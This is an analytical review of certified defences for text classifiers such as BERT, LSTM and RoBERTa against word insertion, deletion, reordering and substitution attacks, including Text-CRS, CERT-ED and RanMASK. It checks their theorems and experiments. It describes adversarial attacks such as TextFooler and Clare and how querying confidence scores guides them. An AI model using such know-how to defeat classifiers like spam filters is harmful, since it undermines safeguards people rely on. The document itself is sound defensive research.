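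| Collection and model | Conventional model's accuracy under attack | Text-CRS, certified accuracy | SAFER, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, LSTM | 76.4% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| AG's News, BERT | 49.4% | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 54.2% | 91.2% | 78.0% |
| Amazon, BERT | 5.3% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 40.2% | 86.0% | 77.8% |
| IMDB, BERT | 7.5% | 83.0% | 80.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute BERT's tolerance of shuffling to its architecture, which represents each word as a weighted sum of all the words in the text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack does much more damage to the conventionally trained BERT than to the LSTM. Training on shuffled texts seems to matter more. It apparently teaches the model not to rely on word order, which it would otherwise use even though these tasks don't require it.

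SAFER never shuffles words, yet it does surprisingly well. With BERT it comes within three points of Text-CRS on all three collections, although its figures are easier to achieve because they don't require a certificate. Many of the successful reorderings may depend on the exact wording, so that replacing a few words with synonyms makes them fail. CISS, another defence against substitution, gives less consistent results. With BERT it classified 88.0% of the reordered Amazon reviews correctly, more than Text-CRS certified, but only 24.8% of the film reviews.

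Word choice therefore seems to give these models nearly all the information they need to sort news by topic and judge whether a review is positive. A review of 81 or 215 words usually contains several signs of the author's opinion, so losing the order of one phrase such as "not good" may not matter much.

It is less clear how far this applies to shorter texts or other tasks. BERT did much worse on shuffled questions in Moradi and Samwald's experiments, but they had not trained it on such questions, so the drop doesn't show how much the task itself depends on order. Zhang and colleagues didn't test tasks in which order often decides the answer, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

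## How Text-CRS treats inserted and deleted words

After a full shuffle, a classifier can respond only to which words a text contains. Text-CRS therefore shuffles the text, so that an insertion or deletion changes only a few rows of the embedding matrix. It then adds Gaussian noise to the rows to defend against insertions, and deletes rows at random to defend against deletions.

### Insertion as a change of rows

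Every text fills a window of n rows, with padding after the last word, so an inserted word pushes one row off the end. Suppose an attacker inserts "not" at the front of "good film" in a window of four. If the words are written in order, the rows change from "good, film, padding, padding" to "not, good, film, padding", so three rows differ. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the padding in the last row with "not" and use the permutation matrix to move it to the front, so only one row of the embedding matrix changes. The reordering has a position shift of 6, because "not" moves three places and each of the other three rows moves one.

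The smoothed classifier shuffles all n rows and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the matrix. Theorem 3 takes its radius from image classification. The prediction stays the same as long as the change in the embedding matrix is smaller than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 1 and shares of 95% and 5%, the radius is 1.64. The size of the change is the Euclidean distance over the whole matrix, so the distances of several inserted words combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Four words, each at distance 1 from the row it replaces, add up to a change of 2.

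Theorem 3 also requires the position shift to stay below the reordering radius, λ(p_A − p_B). According to Theorem 4, a classifier that withstands the reordering alone and the change of embeddings alone also withstands both together. The proof uses the fact that a full shuffle produces the same distribution of copies whatever the original order. Undoing the attacker's reordering therefore changes no probability and leaves only the change of embeddings. This argument is correct and works for every reordering, so the limit on position shift is unnecessary.

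Zhang and colleagues also claim that the insertion certificate is universal, meaning that it covers all four operations they consider: insertion, deletion, reordering and synonym substitution. Reordering changes no embeddings, so it uses up none of the radius. Replacing a word uses up as much of the radius as the distance between the old and new embeddings. Deleting a word uses up as much as the distance between its embedding and the padding vector, which the paper defines as all zeros. The claim follows from Theorem 4, but the number of words the attacker may change depends on the distances between embeddings.

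### How many words the radius covers

The noise level and the number of samples limit the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, and with two classes the radius is 3.81σ.

| Model | Noise levels σ | Largest radius at each |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.38, 0.76, 1.14 |
| BERT | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 1.9, 3.8, 5.7 |

To relate these distances to actual words, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of 65,713 words lies from its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. On BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions from among the five closest words, and about 11% of those from among the 50 closest. On the LSTM, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of random insertions from among the three closest. BERT cannot reach a radius of 2 at the lowest noise level. With two classes, it needs a p_A of 97.7% to reach that radius at the middle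 level and 90.9% at the highest.

These percentages probably describe substitutions better than insertions. The paper defines an insertion's distance as the distance between the new word and the row it pushes out. In a text shorter than the window, that row is padding, so the new word's resemblance to a word already in the text doesn't reduce the distance. In a text that fills the window, the new word pushes out the last word, which could be any word. The 53% figure would apply only if the inserted word were among the five nearest neighbours of the word it pushed out.

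### Deletion as zeroed embeddings

For deletions, the mechanism sets each word's embedding to zero with probability p, independently of the others, and then shuffles all the rows. An attacker's deletion has the same form, since it sets the deleted word's embedding to zero and moves that row to the end.

Theorem 5 gives the number of words that the attacker may delete as the largest δ for which

C(z_max, δ) ≤ p_A/p_B,

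where z_max is the largest z for which C(n, z) p^z (1 − p)^(n − z) ≤ p_B. The expression in the second condition is the probability that the mechanism deletes exactly z of the n words.

For a text of ordinary length, the probability of deleting every word is far smaller than p_B, so z_max is n and the formula no longer depends on the deletion rate. The news items average 43 words. At that length, with p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, the ratio p_A/p_B is 99. One deletion passes because C(43, 1) = 43 is below 99, but two fail because C(43, 2) = 903 is above it.

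Read literally, however, the formula gives 43 words. There is only one way to choose all 43, so C(43, 43) = 1, which is also below 99. The theorem would then guarantee the prediction even after the attacker deleted the whole text. The condition must therefore also hold for every smaller number of deletions, so the answer is again one word.

The likelihood ratio gives the exact answer. Suppose all the words are different and the attacker deletes δ of them. A copy that still contains any of these words can only come from the original. Any other copy is 1/p^δ times as likely to come from the shortened text as from the original, because the mechanism no longer has to delete those δ words.

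Such copies make up a share p^δ of the original's copies. In the worst case, all the copies that do not receive the predicted class are among them, so its share after the attack is at least 1 − (1 − p_A)/p^δ, while the runner-up's is at most p_B/p^δ. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

p^δ > 1 − p_A + p_B.

At a deletion rate of 30% and shares of 99% and 1%, the right side is 0.02. The left side is 0.027 for three deletions and 0.0081 for four, so the exact radius is 3, while Theorem 5 gives 1. When the attacker can only delete words, the pair bound of Huang and colleagues gives the same result, so it is also exact if no word repeats.

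The next table compares the two formulas for two classes. It uses the average text lengths for AG's News, Amazon and IMDB, but the exact radius does not depend on text length.

| Vote | Theorem 5: 43, 81 and 215 words | Exact: deletion rates of 30%, 50% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 1% | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 5, 10 |
| 100,000 copies, all the same | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 12, 24 |

The proof of Theorem 5 uses only the number of words missing from a copy, although a classifier's output can also depend on which words are missing. If only the number mattered, the exact radius in the 43-word example would be 10 instead of 3, since ten deletions raise the average number of missing words only from 12.9 to 19.9. The published formula still gives a radius below 3 because the proof then replaces the likelihood ratios with very loose bounds.

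Together, these two faults can make Theorem 5 certify a prediction that an attacker can change. Take a text of five different words, a deletion rate of 30% and a vote of 84% to 16%. Theorem 5 certifies the prediction against one deletion, because 5 is less than 84/16 = 5.25. But only 30% of the copies lack any given word, and the misclassified 16% may all be among them. If they are and the attacker deletes that word, 16/30 = 53% of the copies get the wrong class and the prediction changes.

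The theorem is therefore false for very short texts. One faulty step is an estimate that ignores copies with fewer than δ words missing, which the shortened text cannot produce. Even if the condition is checked for every smaller number, 100,000 copies classified unanimously would wrongly certify the deletion of an entire text of up to 16 words. For texts of the average lengths in the experiments, the formula is conservative.

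Long texts raise another problem because deleting a word inside the window brings in the first word that had been cut off. Theorem 5 assumes that a zero vector replaces the deleted word, so neither it nor the exact version covers this change. This would affect IMDB reviews that are longer than the window.

### The charge that the certificates are vacuous

In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues argue that the insertion and deletion certificates of Text-CRS provide no edit-distance guarantee for texts of more than two words. They therefore leave Text-CRS out of their experiments, so their results do not show whether CERT-ED or Text-CRS performs better in practice.

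Their main argument concerns the limit on position shift, which Theorem 5 shares with Theorem 3. If an attacker deletes the first word of a text that fills the window, the zeroed row moves n − 1 places to the end and each of the other n − 1 rows moves up by one, for a total position shift of 2(n − 1). The reordering radius is at most n, even when the classifier is certain, so the shift exceeds it whenever n is greater than 2. The certificate then doesn't cover this single deletion, so its radius in edit distance is zero. Inserting a word at the front gives the same shift.

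The calculation is right for a text that fills the window, but most news items are shorter. All padding rows are identical, so when an attacker deletes the first word of a 43-word item, the zeroed row only has to move to place 43. The shift is then 84. At high confidence, the reordering radius for a window of 256 is close to 256, or close to 128 under the paper's other definition of λ, so the theorem as stated covers the shift in such cases.

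The proof of Theorem 4 shows that the limit on position shift is unnecessary. The objection therefore applies to the wording of the theorems, not to what the classifier guarantees. For deletions, the guarantee is the exact radius derived above.

The deletion mechanism of Text-CRS supports a certificate for all three kinds of edit, although Zhang and colleagues do not derive it. If the mechanism zeroes every word that the original and altered texts do not share, the remaining rows have the same distribution for both. The pair bound for deletion smoothing therefore applies here too, provided that both texts fit in the window, each row depends only on its own word, and the model receives deleted words and padding as the same zero vectors. At a deletion rate of 70%, a confidence of 80% is enough to cover any single insertion, deletion or substitution, together with any reordering. At deletion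 rates of 30% and 50%, the bound does not cover even one substitution.

Huang and colleagues also make an argument about insertions that doesn't depend on word order. A certificate in edit distance has to hold whichever words the attacker inserts. If D* is the largest distance between any two embeddings, covering r arbitrary insertions requires a radius of at least √r × D*. According to Huang and colleagues, the radii that Zhang and colleagues report are smaller than D*, and therefore too small to cover even one arbitrary inserted word.

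This argument holds, and the nearest-neighbour figures support it. On BERT, about 47% of insertions chosen from the five closest words fall outside a radius of 2. The Gaussian certificate covers only insertions of words whose embeddings lie near the rows they displace, and an attacker can choose a more distant word.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues repeat the criticism more mildly, writing that such certificates "typically fail to cover edit distance perturbations of any magnitude". They mention no reply from Zhang and colleagues. The milder wording fits the insertion certificate well, but it still doesn't account for what a full shuffle adds to the deletion certificate.

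### Accuracy on unaltered texts

Zhang and colleagues tested each operation at three noise levels on 500 texts per collection. The table shows certified accuracy at the low, middle and high levels. For deletion, these levels are rates of 30%, 50% and 70%.

| Collection and model | Conventional model | Insertion method | Deletion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, LSTM | 91.8% | 88.6%, 88.2%, 82.8% | 91.2%, 90.2%, 88.4% |
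| AG's News, BERT | 93.7% | 93.6%, 93.0%, 91.2% | 94.6%, 93.3%, 92.8% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 89.8% | 85.2%, 79.0%, 75.6% | 88.8%, 88.8%, 87.2% |
| Amazon, BERT | 94.4% | 94.4%, 92.6%, 89.0% | 93.8%, 91.8%, 88.6% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.2% | 82.2%, 79.2%, 71.4% | 86.0%, 85.4%, 84.8% |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.5% | 90.8%, 88.4%, 84.0% | 91.4%, 90.2%, 89.2% |

The paper gives no radius for these figures. Its algorithm returns a certificate whenever the lower bound on p_A exceeds one half, which with 100,000 copies requires about 50.5% of them to receive the predicted label. The radius is then practically zero, so a text can count as certified against deletion when its certificate doesn't cover the deletion of even one word.

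With two classes and a deletion rate of 30%, the exact bound requires a p_A of 85% to certify one deletion. Theorem 5 requires 97.7% for a text of 43 words and 99.5% for one of 215. The percentages in the table are best read as the accuracy of the smoothed classifiers, with abstentions counted as errors. Zhang and colleagues plot certified accuracy at larger radii separately. It declines as the radius grows and drops abruptly to zero at a radius that depends on the noise level.

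Accuracy stays impressively high as more words are deleted. Raising the deletion rate from 30% to 70% lowers average accuracy by only 2.5 points, even though the classifier then sees less than a third of the words, in random order. Gaussian noise lowers accuracy more, especially for the LSTM, which loses an average of 8.7 points between the lowest and highest noise levels, compared with 4.9 for BERT.

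The noise has to be very large in relation to the radius it buys. At σ = 1.5, the noise added to each 768-number BERT embedding has a typical length of about 42, while the radius cannot exceed 5.7 with 100,000 copies. Zhang and colleagues report that training barely converges at such levels, and they use three aids in the insertion experiments:

- They centre the noise on the average embedding instead of on zero. This adds the same constant to every copy, so it does not affect the guarantee.
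- For the LSTM, they add two fully connected layers that try to reconstruct the clean embeddings from the noisy ones.
- For BERT, they first train with weak noise, at σ = 0.1, and then continue with strong noise.

Together, the first two aids raised the LSTM's average accuracy from 79.2% to 84.1%. Elsewhere the paper credits the reconstruction layers alone with a gain of 10%. Starting from weak noise mattered most, raising BERT's accuracy on film reviews at σ = 1.5 from 50%, no better than guessing, to 84%. The deletion method needed none of these aids.

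Drawing more copies also raised certified accuracy against insertion, particularly on IMDB. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger space of possible noise for long texts. But the length of a text doesn't affect the precision of the estimate, which depends only on the number of copies and the share that get the predicted class. A more likely explanation is that votes on film reviews are more often close.

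### Accuracy on texts that have already been attacked

In the paper's introduction, Zhang and colleagues highlight an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, measured on texts that an attack had already altered. As in the reordering test, they gave the smoothed classifiers 500 altered texts from each attack, all of which had fooled the conventional model.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is normally measured on unaltered texts and is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of that size. Here it is measured on altered texts, and each certificate is centred on the altered text. An altered text counts if the smoothed classifier gives it the right class and the lower bound on p_A exceeds one half, which requires about 51.1% of the 20,000 copies to receive that class. This does not show that a certificate for the original text would have covered the alteration. All the attacks targeted the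 conventional model, so the experiment also does not show what an attacker could do by targeting the smoothed classifier directly.

Three of the five attacks, BAE-Insert, InputReduction and SynonymInsert, insert or delete words. The first two are described at the beginning. SynonymInsert, from the attack library TextAttack, adds synonyms of words already in the text. Each cell below gives the certified accuracy of Text-CRS, then the ordinary accuracy of SAFER, the synonym-based method, which has no guarantee against these attacks.

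| Collection and model | SynonymInsert | BAE-Insert | InputReduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, LSTM | 84.2%; 77.6% | not tested | 78.4%; 65.8% |
| AG's News, BERT | 83.6%; 77.8% | 79.4%; 79.8% | 68.4%; 55.8% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 71.8%; 64.0% | not tested | 74.2%; 71.2% |
| Amazon, BERT | 80.6%; 67.8% | 71.2%; 70.4% | 82.0%; 68.6% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 69.6%; 66.8% | not tested | 77.0%; 68.8% |
| IMDB, BERT | 86.2%; 76.8% | 80.6%; 77.0% | 82.8%; 70.6% |

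Text-CRS outperforms SAFER by an average of 10 points against deletion. The difference is only 1.4 points against BAE-Insert, so noise designed for insertions hardly improves on synonym noise when the inserted words come from a language model. Many of these attacks seem to depend on exactly how the conventional model responds to the text, and different kinds of noise can disrupt that.

Some of the errors may also be reasonable, because an attack can change what a text means. Zhang and colleagues checked this with ChatGPT, as they did for reordering, and found that 66 to 89% of the successful insertion attacks and 73 to 78% of the successful deletion attacks kept a meaning similar to the original.

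The paper's introduction describes the average of 81.7% as a 64% improvement over earlier methods. The 64% is a difference in percentage points, and it counts SAFER's certified accuracy as zero on the four attacks that do not substitute synonyms. The lead is 5.5 points when measured by SAFER's ordinary accuracy over all five attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the universality claim by running the insertion method against all five attacks. The table compares its average certified accuracy with that of the method designed for each operation.

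| Attack | Method for that operation | Insertion method |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (substitution) | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| WordReorder | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| SynonymInsert | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| BAE-Insert | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| InputReduction (deletion) | 77.1% | 69.9% |

They call the loss slight, which is true for reordering but not for substitution and deletion. For the LSTM on film reviews, accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler falls from 84.6% to 64.2%. The test also does not examine the universal guarantee, because it counts correct majority votes on altered texts without checking whether each text's embedding distance from the original is within the certified radius.

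## What deletion smoothing certifies on text

The CERT-ED experiments measure certificates centred on unaltered test texts, with radii counted in whole words. Huang and colleagues published them in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024. They trained RoBERTa on the AG's News topics, the IMDB film reviews, the SpamAssassin emails, the LUN collection of unreliable news, and SatNews, a collection of satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words. They included the last three because many attackers would like to get spam or false news past a filter, while few have a reason to change the topic of a news item or the verdict of a film review.

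### Masking as the baseline

The experiments compare CERT-ED with RanMASK, which masks words and certifies only against substitutions. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, replace a fixed share of the words with the placeholder that BERT and RoBERTa were originally trained to fill in, so the base classifier's input marks where words are missing.

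Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker who changes d words can lower the confidence by at most βΔ. Δ is the probability that at least one of the changed words stays visible in a copy, and β is the share of those copies that received the predicted class before the attack. Setting β to 1 gives the usual bound for randomized ablation. Zeng and colleagues obtain larger radii by estimating β as an average over random sets of changed positions. This average is almost equal to the confidence μ, so they use μ instead.

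But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random, so the estimate doesn't guarantee safety against the worst attack. Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy shows one of them, and the base classifier returns the right class for 14 of the 20. Then μ is 0.7, and five substitutions seem safe because 0.7 × 15/20 = 0.525. But if the attacker replaces five of the 14 helpful words, only nine remain, and the share of correct copies can fall to 0.45.

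Huang and colleagues do not say whether they used this estimate for their RanMASK radii. They report a median radius of 4 on AG's News with 90% of the words masked, while Zeng and colleagues report 5, so Huang and colleagues may have used the stricter bound. If they did use the estimate, the comparison favours RanMASK.

### Accuracy and median radius

Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then the median certified radius, at the stated deletion or masking rate. The last row gives the upper limit on CERT-ED's radius, which depends only on the deletion rate.

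| Collection | Unsmoothed RoBERTa | Method | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 94.8% | RanMASK | 93.9%; 2 | 92.4%; 4 | 88.9%; 4 |
| | | CERT-ED | 93.3%; 2 | 91.7%; 3 | 87.8%; 3 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | RanMASK | 90.2%; 1 | 86.9%; 2 | 50.0%; 2 |
| | | CERT-ED | 89.6%; 1 | 88.3%; 2 | 85.6%; 3 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | RanMASK | 97.9%; 3 | 97.7%; 6 | 96.1%; 11 |
| | | CERT-ED | 97.8%; 3 | 97.8%; 6 | 97.8%; 10 |
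| LUN | 99.2% | RanMASK | 98.7%; 3 | 97.9%; 6 | 95.6%; 10 |
| | | CERT-ED | 98.9%; 3 | 98.3%; 6 | 96.1%; 10 |
| SatNews | 94.2% | RanMASK | 93.1%; 2 | 92.1%; 4 | 90.1%; 7 |
| | | CERT-ED | 95.6%; 2 | 93.2%; 5 | 92.1%; 8 |
| Ceiling | | CERT-ED | 3 | 6 | 13 |

CERT-ED and RanMASK have nearly the same median radii, although CERT-ED also covers insertions and deletions. The wider guarantee therefore comes with little or no loss in performance on the four collections of longer texts. For the short news items, RanMASK is more accurate at every rate and has the larger radius at the two higher rates.

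Huang and colleagues suggest that masks help with short texts because they preserve the length and position of the words. The number of surviving words may matter too. At a 90% masking rate, RanMASK always leaves four words of a 38-word text visible, while CERT-ED, deleting at the same rate, leaves two or fewer in a quarter of its copies.

Deletion works better than masking on long texts, probably because RoBERTa reads at most 512 word pieces and can miss the end of a long review. Deletion shortens the review, so the model can read words from the whole text, while masking leaves the length unchanged. The longest quarter of IMDB reviews average 461 words. On these, accuracy at a 90% deletion or masking rate is 87.3% for CERT-ED and 81.9% for RanMASK, compared with 89.5% without smoothing. On the shortest quarter, RanMASK is slightly ahead, at 89.6% to 88.9%. The 512-piece limit may also help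 explain why CERT-ED beats the unsmoothed model on SatNews at a deletion rate of 80%.

RanMASK's 50% accuracy on IMDB at a 95% masking rate is no better than guessing, so its median radius at that rate means little. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar failure on SST2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, where accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 81.4% with 80% masked and 49.6% with 90% masked.

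### Counting the texts that a certificate covers

The two methods' radii use different distance measures, so comparing the radii doesn't show which guarantee covers more texts. Huang and colleagues instead compare certified cardinality, the number of distinct texts within the certified radius.

A small case shows how to count them. Take the text "good film" and a vocabulary of only three words: "good", "film" and "bad".

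- Within Hamming distance 1 there are five texts, the original and four in which one of the two words has become one of the two alternatives.
- Edit distance 1 adds two texts with one word deleted, "good" and "film".
- It also adds seven texts with one word inserted. There are three places for a new word and three words to choose from, but some choices give the same text. Adding a second "good" before or after the first one makes no difference.

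The Hamming certificate covers five texts and the edit-distance certificate covers 14. Different edits can produce the same text, so exact counting takes a lot of computation at larger radii. Huang and colleagues therefore use a lower bound, based on a proof that a text made of one repeated word has the fewest neighbours. For "good good", the edit-distance certificate covers 13 texts. On real texts, they estimate that the bound is about a tenth of the true count.

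With RoBERTa's full vocabulary, the number of texts a certificate covers depends much more on how many edits it allows than on which kinds. At a radius of 6, an edit-distance certificate for a long text covers about 2⁶, or 64, times as many texts as a Hamming certificate. For a 228-word email, raising the radius from 6 to 7 multiplies the number of texts the edit-distance certificate covers by about three million.

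On SatNews at a rate of 95%, CERT-ED's median count is about 47 million times RanMASK's, mainly because its median radius is 8 and RanMASK's is 7. Huang and colleagues also report that CERT-ED's certificates on SatNews cover up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts at the same certified accuracy. For articles of this length, a factor of 10¹⁰ corresponds to between one and two extra edits.

A larger count doesn't mean better protection against the texts an attacker would choose. Nearly all the texts in the count contain arbitrary words from the vocabulary, which a reader would notice. If an attacker considers 50 plausible replacements for each word of a 38-word item, there are 1,900 texts with one substitution to try, about 0.1% of the 1.9 million in the count.

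Suppose another method guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same when any or all of the 38 words were replaced, each by one fixed synonym. It would cover 2³⁸ texts, about 275 billion. A certificate for any two substitutions covers more, about 1.8 trillion, but the synonym certificate would be far more useful against an attacker who paraphrases the whole item. Certified cardinality therefore works best for comparing methods that allow any word in the vocabulary, as CERT-ED and RanMASK do.

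### Which tasks survive heavy deletion

At a deletion rate of 90%, the median certified radius is 6 for spam and LUN, which is the maximum possible, 5 for SatNews, 3 for AG's News and 2 for IMDB. The spam emails and IMDB film reviews have almost the same average length, so length can't explain the difference in their radii.

These medians also show how well the base classifier predicts from a tenth of the words. With two classes, a radius of 6 requires at least 96.9% of the copies to receive the predicted class, so the vote is nearly unanimous for at least half the emails. For the median film review, the lower bound on the confidence is between 69.0%, the minimum for a radius of 2, and 77.1%, the minimum for a radius of 3.

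The difference grows when fewer words survive. At a deletion rate of 99%, a copy of an email or a film review has a little over two words on average. Accuracy is still 84.2% on spam, 86.9% on LUN and 85.8% on SatNews, but 68.0% on IMDB. The median radii are 25, 19, 16 and 6 respectively, well below the ceiling of 68. At this rate, a radius of 6 requires only about 56% of the copies to vote for the predicted class, so raising the deletion rate can enlarge a certificate even if the vote becomes closer.

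Zeng and colleagues explain the difficulty with sentiment by imagining a text of neutral words in which only "love" shows the author's opinion. Once the masking rate exceeds one half, "love" is missing from most copies, and a majority vote no longer recovers the right class. At a deletion rate of 90%, it remains in one copy out of ten. A review needs at least seven such words for most copies to contain one of them, and 14 at 95%. The ceiling on the radius is one lower in each case, because it is the largest number of words that random deletion removes together from at least half the copies.

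Spam and unreliable news probably contain clues throughout the text, such as typical vocabulary, but these may result from how researchers assembled the dataset. If the satirical and genuine articles come from different publishers, for instance, a classifier could do well by recognising a publisher's habits. The certificate would then guarantee a stable answer based on those habits, even if they are of little use for identifying satire elsewhere.

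For sentiment classification, a small radius is partly correct behaviour, because changing one word, such as "likes" to "hates", can reverse the correct label. Zeng and colleagues count an altered text as adversarial only if people would still give it the original label, but the certificates have no such condition.

Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas detecting false news usually depends on features of the whole text. In *AdaptDel*, they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. It is a better surrogate for spam and news than for opinions, since a few edits seldom turn a spam message into ordinary mail.

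### Training and certification time

The shorter copies save time in training as well as in certification. Multiplying the number of training rounds by the time per round gives a total training time on the five collections of about 12 hours with deletion, 18 without smoothing and 35 with masking.

With 5,000 copies per text, CERT-ED took 2.4 seconds to certify a text from AG's News and 5.8 seconds for one from SatNews, while RanMASK took 4.0 and 17.8 seconds. CERT-ED was 1.7 times as fast on the short AG's News items and between three and a little over four times as fast on the other collections. The speed difference also affected the attack experiments.

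### Direct attacks

In a direct attack, the attacker sees the confidence of the classifier under attack and uses it to choose each change. Huang and colleagues ran five such attacks on 1,000 test texts from each collection, with 90% of the words deleted or masked:

- Clare can insert words as well as replace them.
- BAE-I is the insertion-only version of BAE.
- BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words.
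- DeepWordBug alters characters within words.

Each cell gives the accuracy under attack of unsmoothed RoBERTa, RanMASK and CERT-ED, in that order and in per cent.

| Collection | Clare | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 29.5; 77.3; 67.9 | 58.5; 79.6; 78.1 | 29.0; 45.1; 54.4 | 22.1; 48.5; 56.1 | 43.5; 47.7; 56.9 |
| IMDB | 50.3; 85.5; 82.3 | 28.1; 81.9; 71.1 | 9.2; 52.4; 55.3 | 8.0; 53.0; 54.0 | 30.0; 45.9; 49.9 |
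| SpamAssassin | 92.1; 95.4; 95.2 | 94.8; 96.0; 94.9 | 54.6; 93.5; 94.7 | 36.2; 93.9; 95.5 | 80.2; 92.1; 94.3 |
| LUN | 91.5; 93.8; 95.3 | 80.1; 96.4; 96.6 | 57.2; 88.8; 92.4 | 64.6; 90.5; 93.9 | 78.5; 90.5; 93.3 |
| SatNews | 84.5; 91.2; 93.2 | 58.6; 91.2; 91.7 | 51.3; 74.5; 83.3 | 50.7; 80.7; 83.5 | 61.4; 80.8; 81.8 |

CERT-ED does better than RanMASK against every substitution and character attack, by up to 9.3 points. It does worse against both Clare and BAE-I on AG's News, IMDB and SpamAssassin, by up to 10.8 points for BAE-I on IMDB. This is surprising, since CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not.

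Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of attempts. They stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted it as a failure if it had not yet changed the prediction. Because CERT-ED runs faster, an attacker can try more changes in that time. On AG's News, Clare averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK, with a maximum of 10,000.

The 600-second limit on each attack strongly affected the results. On IMDB, the average Clare attack lasted 527 seconds against RanMASK and 504 against CERT-ED, and most of the Clare and BAE-I attacks on RanMASK ran out of time. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either smoothed classifier ran out of time, so the 93.2% and 91.2% in the table are just the accuracies on unaltered texts. CERT-ED's apparent advantage there is not evidence that it resists Clare better.

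The time limit affected the substitution attacks less because they finished sooner. On IMDB, TextFooler took an average of 173 seconds against CERT-ED and 302 against RanMASK. CERT-ED's lead against these attacks is more convincing because the time limit, if anything, favoured RanMASK. Limiting only the number of queries would have made the comparison fairer for all five attacks, but the attacks already took 200 days on an A100 graphics processor, and this would have required even more computation.

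### Transfer attacks

In the transfer experiments, Huang and colleagues attacked unsmoothed RoBERTa, kept the altered texts it misclassified, and tested both methods' smoothed classifiers on them. The table shows the accuracy on these texts, averaged over the five attacks.

| Collection | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| IMDB | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| SpamAssassin | 92.3% | 92.6% |
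| LUN | 89.4% | 94.0% |
| SatNews | 79.5% | 85.1% |

These results support the explanation based on query counts. On AG's News and IMDB, the two methods are within half a point of each other on both Clare and BAE-I texts. If deletion were inherently weaker against inserted words, CERT-ED should have done worse here too, although texts chosen to fool another model are a milder test than a direct attack.

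RanMASK still leads against both attacks on SpamAssassin, but the percentages are consistent with sets of only 59 and 47 texts, so each lead is one email. On SatNews, CERT-ED leads by 5.6 points after the attack, but it already led by 4.0 points on the same texts before the attack.

Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED wins in 38 of 50 settings, 20 under direct attacks and 18 under transfer attacks. Their published figures show 19 wins under direct attacks and 18 under transfer attacks, 37 in total.

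### How much of the resistance comes from noisy scores

Direct attacks find useful edits by measuring small changes in confidence, which smoothing makes hard to detect. Huang and colleagues used only 100 copies per prediction in the attack experiments to save time. If 90% of the copies receive the predicted class, the observed share typically varies by about three points between batches. At a deletion rate of 90%, replacing one word can change the true share by at most ten points, and probably by far less for most words. The attack may therefore rank words largely by chance.

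Zeng and colleagues found a related effect when they compared two ways of combining the predictions for the masked copies. On AG's News, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler was 55.1% when it took a vote over the predicted classes and 42.7% when it averaged the scores. Voting hides score changes that are too small to alter any copy's predicted class, so the attacker gets less guidance.

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that random masking resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and less well as the number of copies increased. It concludes that much of the resistance comes from obscuring the information the attacker needs. Deletion smoothing may have the same weakness, in which case an attacker who could run thousands of copies per query would do more damage than the direct attacks in the table. The certificates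 do not depend on obscuring this information.

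## What deletion smoothing certifies on malware

A malware detector smoothed in the same way as CERT-ED still classified 98.1% of files correctly with 99% of the bytes deleted, whereas CERT-ED's predictions of a short news item's topic were no better than guesses with 99% of the words deleted. The resulting radii are much larger than any for text, but attackers can also change far more of a program than of an email without anyone noticing.

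### Detecting malware from raw bytes

A detector can run a suspicious program and monitor its behaviour, or it can use static analysis, which inspects the file without running it. Running the program requires a specially prepared virtual machine, and some malware recognises such machines and behaves harmlessly there. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses static analysis for its network, MalConv. Deletion smoothing needs static analysis too, because a program with most of its bytes missing generally won't run. Huang and colleagues suggest that one could instead delete entries from a log of the program's behaviour, but leave this to future work.

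MalConv converts each byte into a short vector and applies 128 filters to successive windows of 500 bytes. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file and classifies the file from these 128 values. Raff and colleagues deliberately discarded the location of each response because the parts of a Windows executable can come in almost any order.

MalConv is an old design, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a more recent move towards Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The certificate would also apply to Transformers, but their accuracy on files with much of their content deleted would have to be measured separately.

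Huang and colleagues cut files off after 2 MB, so inserting a byte near the front of a longer file also pushes one off the end. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because in the pair bound one inserted byte and one lost byte together count the same as a single substitution.

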